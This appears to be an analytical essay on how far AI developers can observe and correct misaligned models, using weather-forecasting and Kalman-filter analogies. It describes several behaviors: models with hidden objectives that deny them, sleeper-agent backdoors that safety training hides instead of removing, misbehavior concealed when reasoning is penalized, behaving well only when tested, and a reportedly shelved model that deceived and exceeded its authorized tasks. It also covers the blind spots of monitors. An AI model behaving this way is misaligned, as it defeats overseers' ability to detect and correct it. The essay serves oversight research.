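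An AI developer could do the same by rerunning recorded cases with one layer of monitoring switched off. OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and asks red teams to attack the system. But the record contains only incidents that somebody found. If the monitor being tested found them, its catch rate on those cases will be misleadingly high.

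A second source of reports helps estimate how many cases a monitor misses. An earlier OpenAI monitor of internal coding agents flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as other cases. Suppose employees had reported 20 cases. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an overseer could be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses less than about 14 percent of such cases. But employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehavior, which is probably also easier for a monitor to catch, so the figure wouldn't apply to subtle cases.

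To test an instrument that doesn't exist yet, forecasters run a good weather model for several weeks and treat the result as the real atmosphere. They calculate what each instrument would have read in it, add realistic errors, and give only those readings to a separate assimilation system. Because they know the simulated atmosphere's state everywhere, they can measure the system's error even where there are no instruments.

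This method gives overly optimistic results if the assimilation system uses the same model that produced the simulated truth, because the forecasts then have no model error. Forecasters therefore use two different models. They also check the simulation by withholding an existing instrument's data from both the simulated and the real system. If accuracy drops by a similar amount in both, they have more reason to trust the simulation's results for a new instrument.

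### Auditors looking for planted flaws

AI researchers simulate a known truth by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know about it to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if people wouldn't want it. They first trained the model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others it hadn't been trained to exploit.

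Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data all found its hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. This fits the idea that outputs alone may not reveal a hidden state, but the experiment was small. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, its failure also can't show which mattered more.

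Researchers have since built a larger test in which an AI agent audits 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it denies when asked directly. Tools that read internal signals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the models, especially when other AI models generated a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent much, apparently because it didn't know how to use them.

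The two results don't necessarily conflict. The human teams could search the training data for the source of the model's goal, and auditors don't need inside access to find a planted flaw that shows up readily under varied questioning. Success in the larger test also varied greatly with how researchers had planted the flaw. Models trained on written documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behavior, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still.

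Tests with planted flaws have the same weakness as tests with a simulated atmosphere, because the results depend on how closely the test case resembles the real one. Most of the models with planted flaws are fairly small, and their flaws came from artificial training. A developer could check the method as forecasters do, by comparing how well an audit tool detects planted flaws with how well it detects flaws that arose by accident. Models that learned to exploit their rewards during ordinary training would be good test cases for accidental flaws.

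### Does retraining remove a flaw or hide it?

Once an audit finds a flaw, the developer has to know whether a correction worked. In *Sleeper Agents*, an influential early study, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior could even teach a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

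Researchers had planted that trigger deliberately. Nobody planted one in the GPT-4o that Dubiński and colleagues repaired, but it also gave some misaligned answers when prompts resembled the bad data it was originally trained on. The choice of what to penalize matters too, because penalizing written reasoning, as Baker and colleagues did, could hide misbehavior without ending it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues' AI agents designed training methods that also reduced problems on a test the agents hadn't used. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's real failures and found that doing better on them also led to safer behavior in use. The company had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

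That last case doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because OpenAI added a new monitor at the same time. There were also few replayed situations, and the model didn't always attempt the same misaligned action again, partly because of randomness. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that finding failures through gradual deployment can work if developers use the failures to identify the underlying problem, but that patching each visible failure amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". The objection is fair but hard to apply in advance, because a patch and a real repair could produce the same results on every test a developer has.

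A more informative test would withhold some known triggers from the retraining and check whether the model still responds to them. Developers could also measure how many new training examples it takes to bring the flaw back. If it takes far fewer than it took to create the flaw, the retraining probably suppressed the flaw without removing it. Neither test can prove that no other trigger exists.

Developers can also cancel a model's release instead of changing the model. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

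OpenAI could withhold the model based on this evidence without knowing what had caused the problem, whereas retraining requires an explanation or at least a good guess. Withholding a model protects the public from its flaws, including any the tests missed. But the company loses a product, and its own staff are still exposed to the flaws if they keep using the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

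OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The release doesn't show whether retraining had removed the tendencies found in GPT-6.1, because a model can pass an alignment test either by having better dispositions or by behaving better only when tested. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that the tests could stop a release. The testers' remarks about GPT-4o had not stopped that model's release.

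### A Kalman filter for an agent's health

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) proposes applying data assimilation directly to AI agents. It combines 20 signals from a running agent into one health score from 0 to 100. The signals include memory use, response length, repeated errors and the consistency of the agent's answers. A Kalman filter and other methods then forecast the score eight hours ahead, so that operators can step in before the agent deteriorates.

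Liu tested the system on six agents for 15 days. The Kalman filter did worse than exponential smoothing, a simpler method that gives more weight to recent values. The filter assumed that the score would stay fairly steady, so its forecasts were too high when the score fell. About three-quarters of the combined forecasts were too optimistic. Liu describes this optimism as a deliberate choice that spares operators unnecessary worry, but a forecaster would treat it as a bias to correct, especially in a system meant to give warnings.

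Exponential smoothing was off by 1.2 points on average and predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8 percent of the time. But the score fell in 76.8 percent of the eight-hour periods, so always predicting a fall would have been right just as often. The 15 days also included only two episodes of deterioration, too few to show whether the warnings work.

The more basic problem is that the forecasts predict the score and not the agent's behavior, and a better filter wouldn't change that. Suppose the 20 signals have equal weight and the one that reflects honesty falls from 90 to 10. The score falls by only 4 points, well within the 10-point margin that Liu uses to count a forecast as accurate. Liu's weights adapt to conditions, so the actual fall could be larger, but Liu designed the score so that no single signal moves it much. If none of the signals reflects honesty, the score won't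 move at all when the agent deceives its users, and the filter's forecasts will remain accurate.

Before Liu's system had its own sensors inside the agents, the agents could deteriorate significantly while the outside measurements looked normal. Liu reports that once those sensors were in place, the score began to track the agents' real condition, and 16 of the 20 factors relied directly on sensor data. The improvement came from measuring more of the state, which no change to the filter could have achieved.

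### Which conditions for observability are met?

Kálmán's rank test and the definition of detectability both require a mathematical description of how the state changes and how it produces the readings. For a deployed AI system, only part of that description is available.

| Condition | Status for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Sensors can read the stored state | Met for weights, context and memory |
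| There is a record of outputs | Met where monitoring or logging covers the run |
| The inputs are known | Mostly met in tests, only partly in real use |
| The sizes of measurement errors are known | Mostly unmet |
| There are equations for how dispositions change | Unmet |
| Whatever the outputs don't reveal dies out | Can't yet be stated |
| Corrections can reach every kind of drift | Can't yet be stated |

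The last two conditions, unlike the unmet ones, may hold, but nobody knows how to test them. To check whether hidden drift dies out, an engineer needs a list of the independent ways a system can drift and the growth rate of each. AI researchers can't make this list because they have no agreed set of variables for a model's dispositions. For the same reason, they can't say whether retraining reaches everything that might go wrong.

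Audits can partly substitute for the rank test. If auditors can't tell a model with a planted flaw from one without it, their measurements have a blind spot, at least as those auditors used them. If they can, they have shown only that they can recognize that flaw in that model. Passing many such audits would make an undetected flaw less likely, as a long run of clean conversations does, but it wouldn't amount to passing the rank test.

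Developers can do better on narrower questions. If every connection from a training environment to the internet has to pass through a device that logs it, developers can tell from the log whether an agent has gone online, whatever its dispositions are. This makes the agent's internet access functionally observable, and developers can also control it by closing the connection. The guarantee depends on the device and the isolation working as intended, which engineers can test with ordinary security methods. Developers can't tell from the log whether the same agent would try to go online in a new situation, because that depends on its dispositions.
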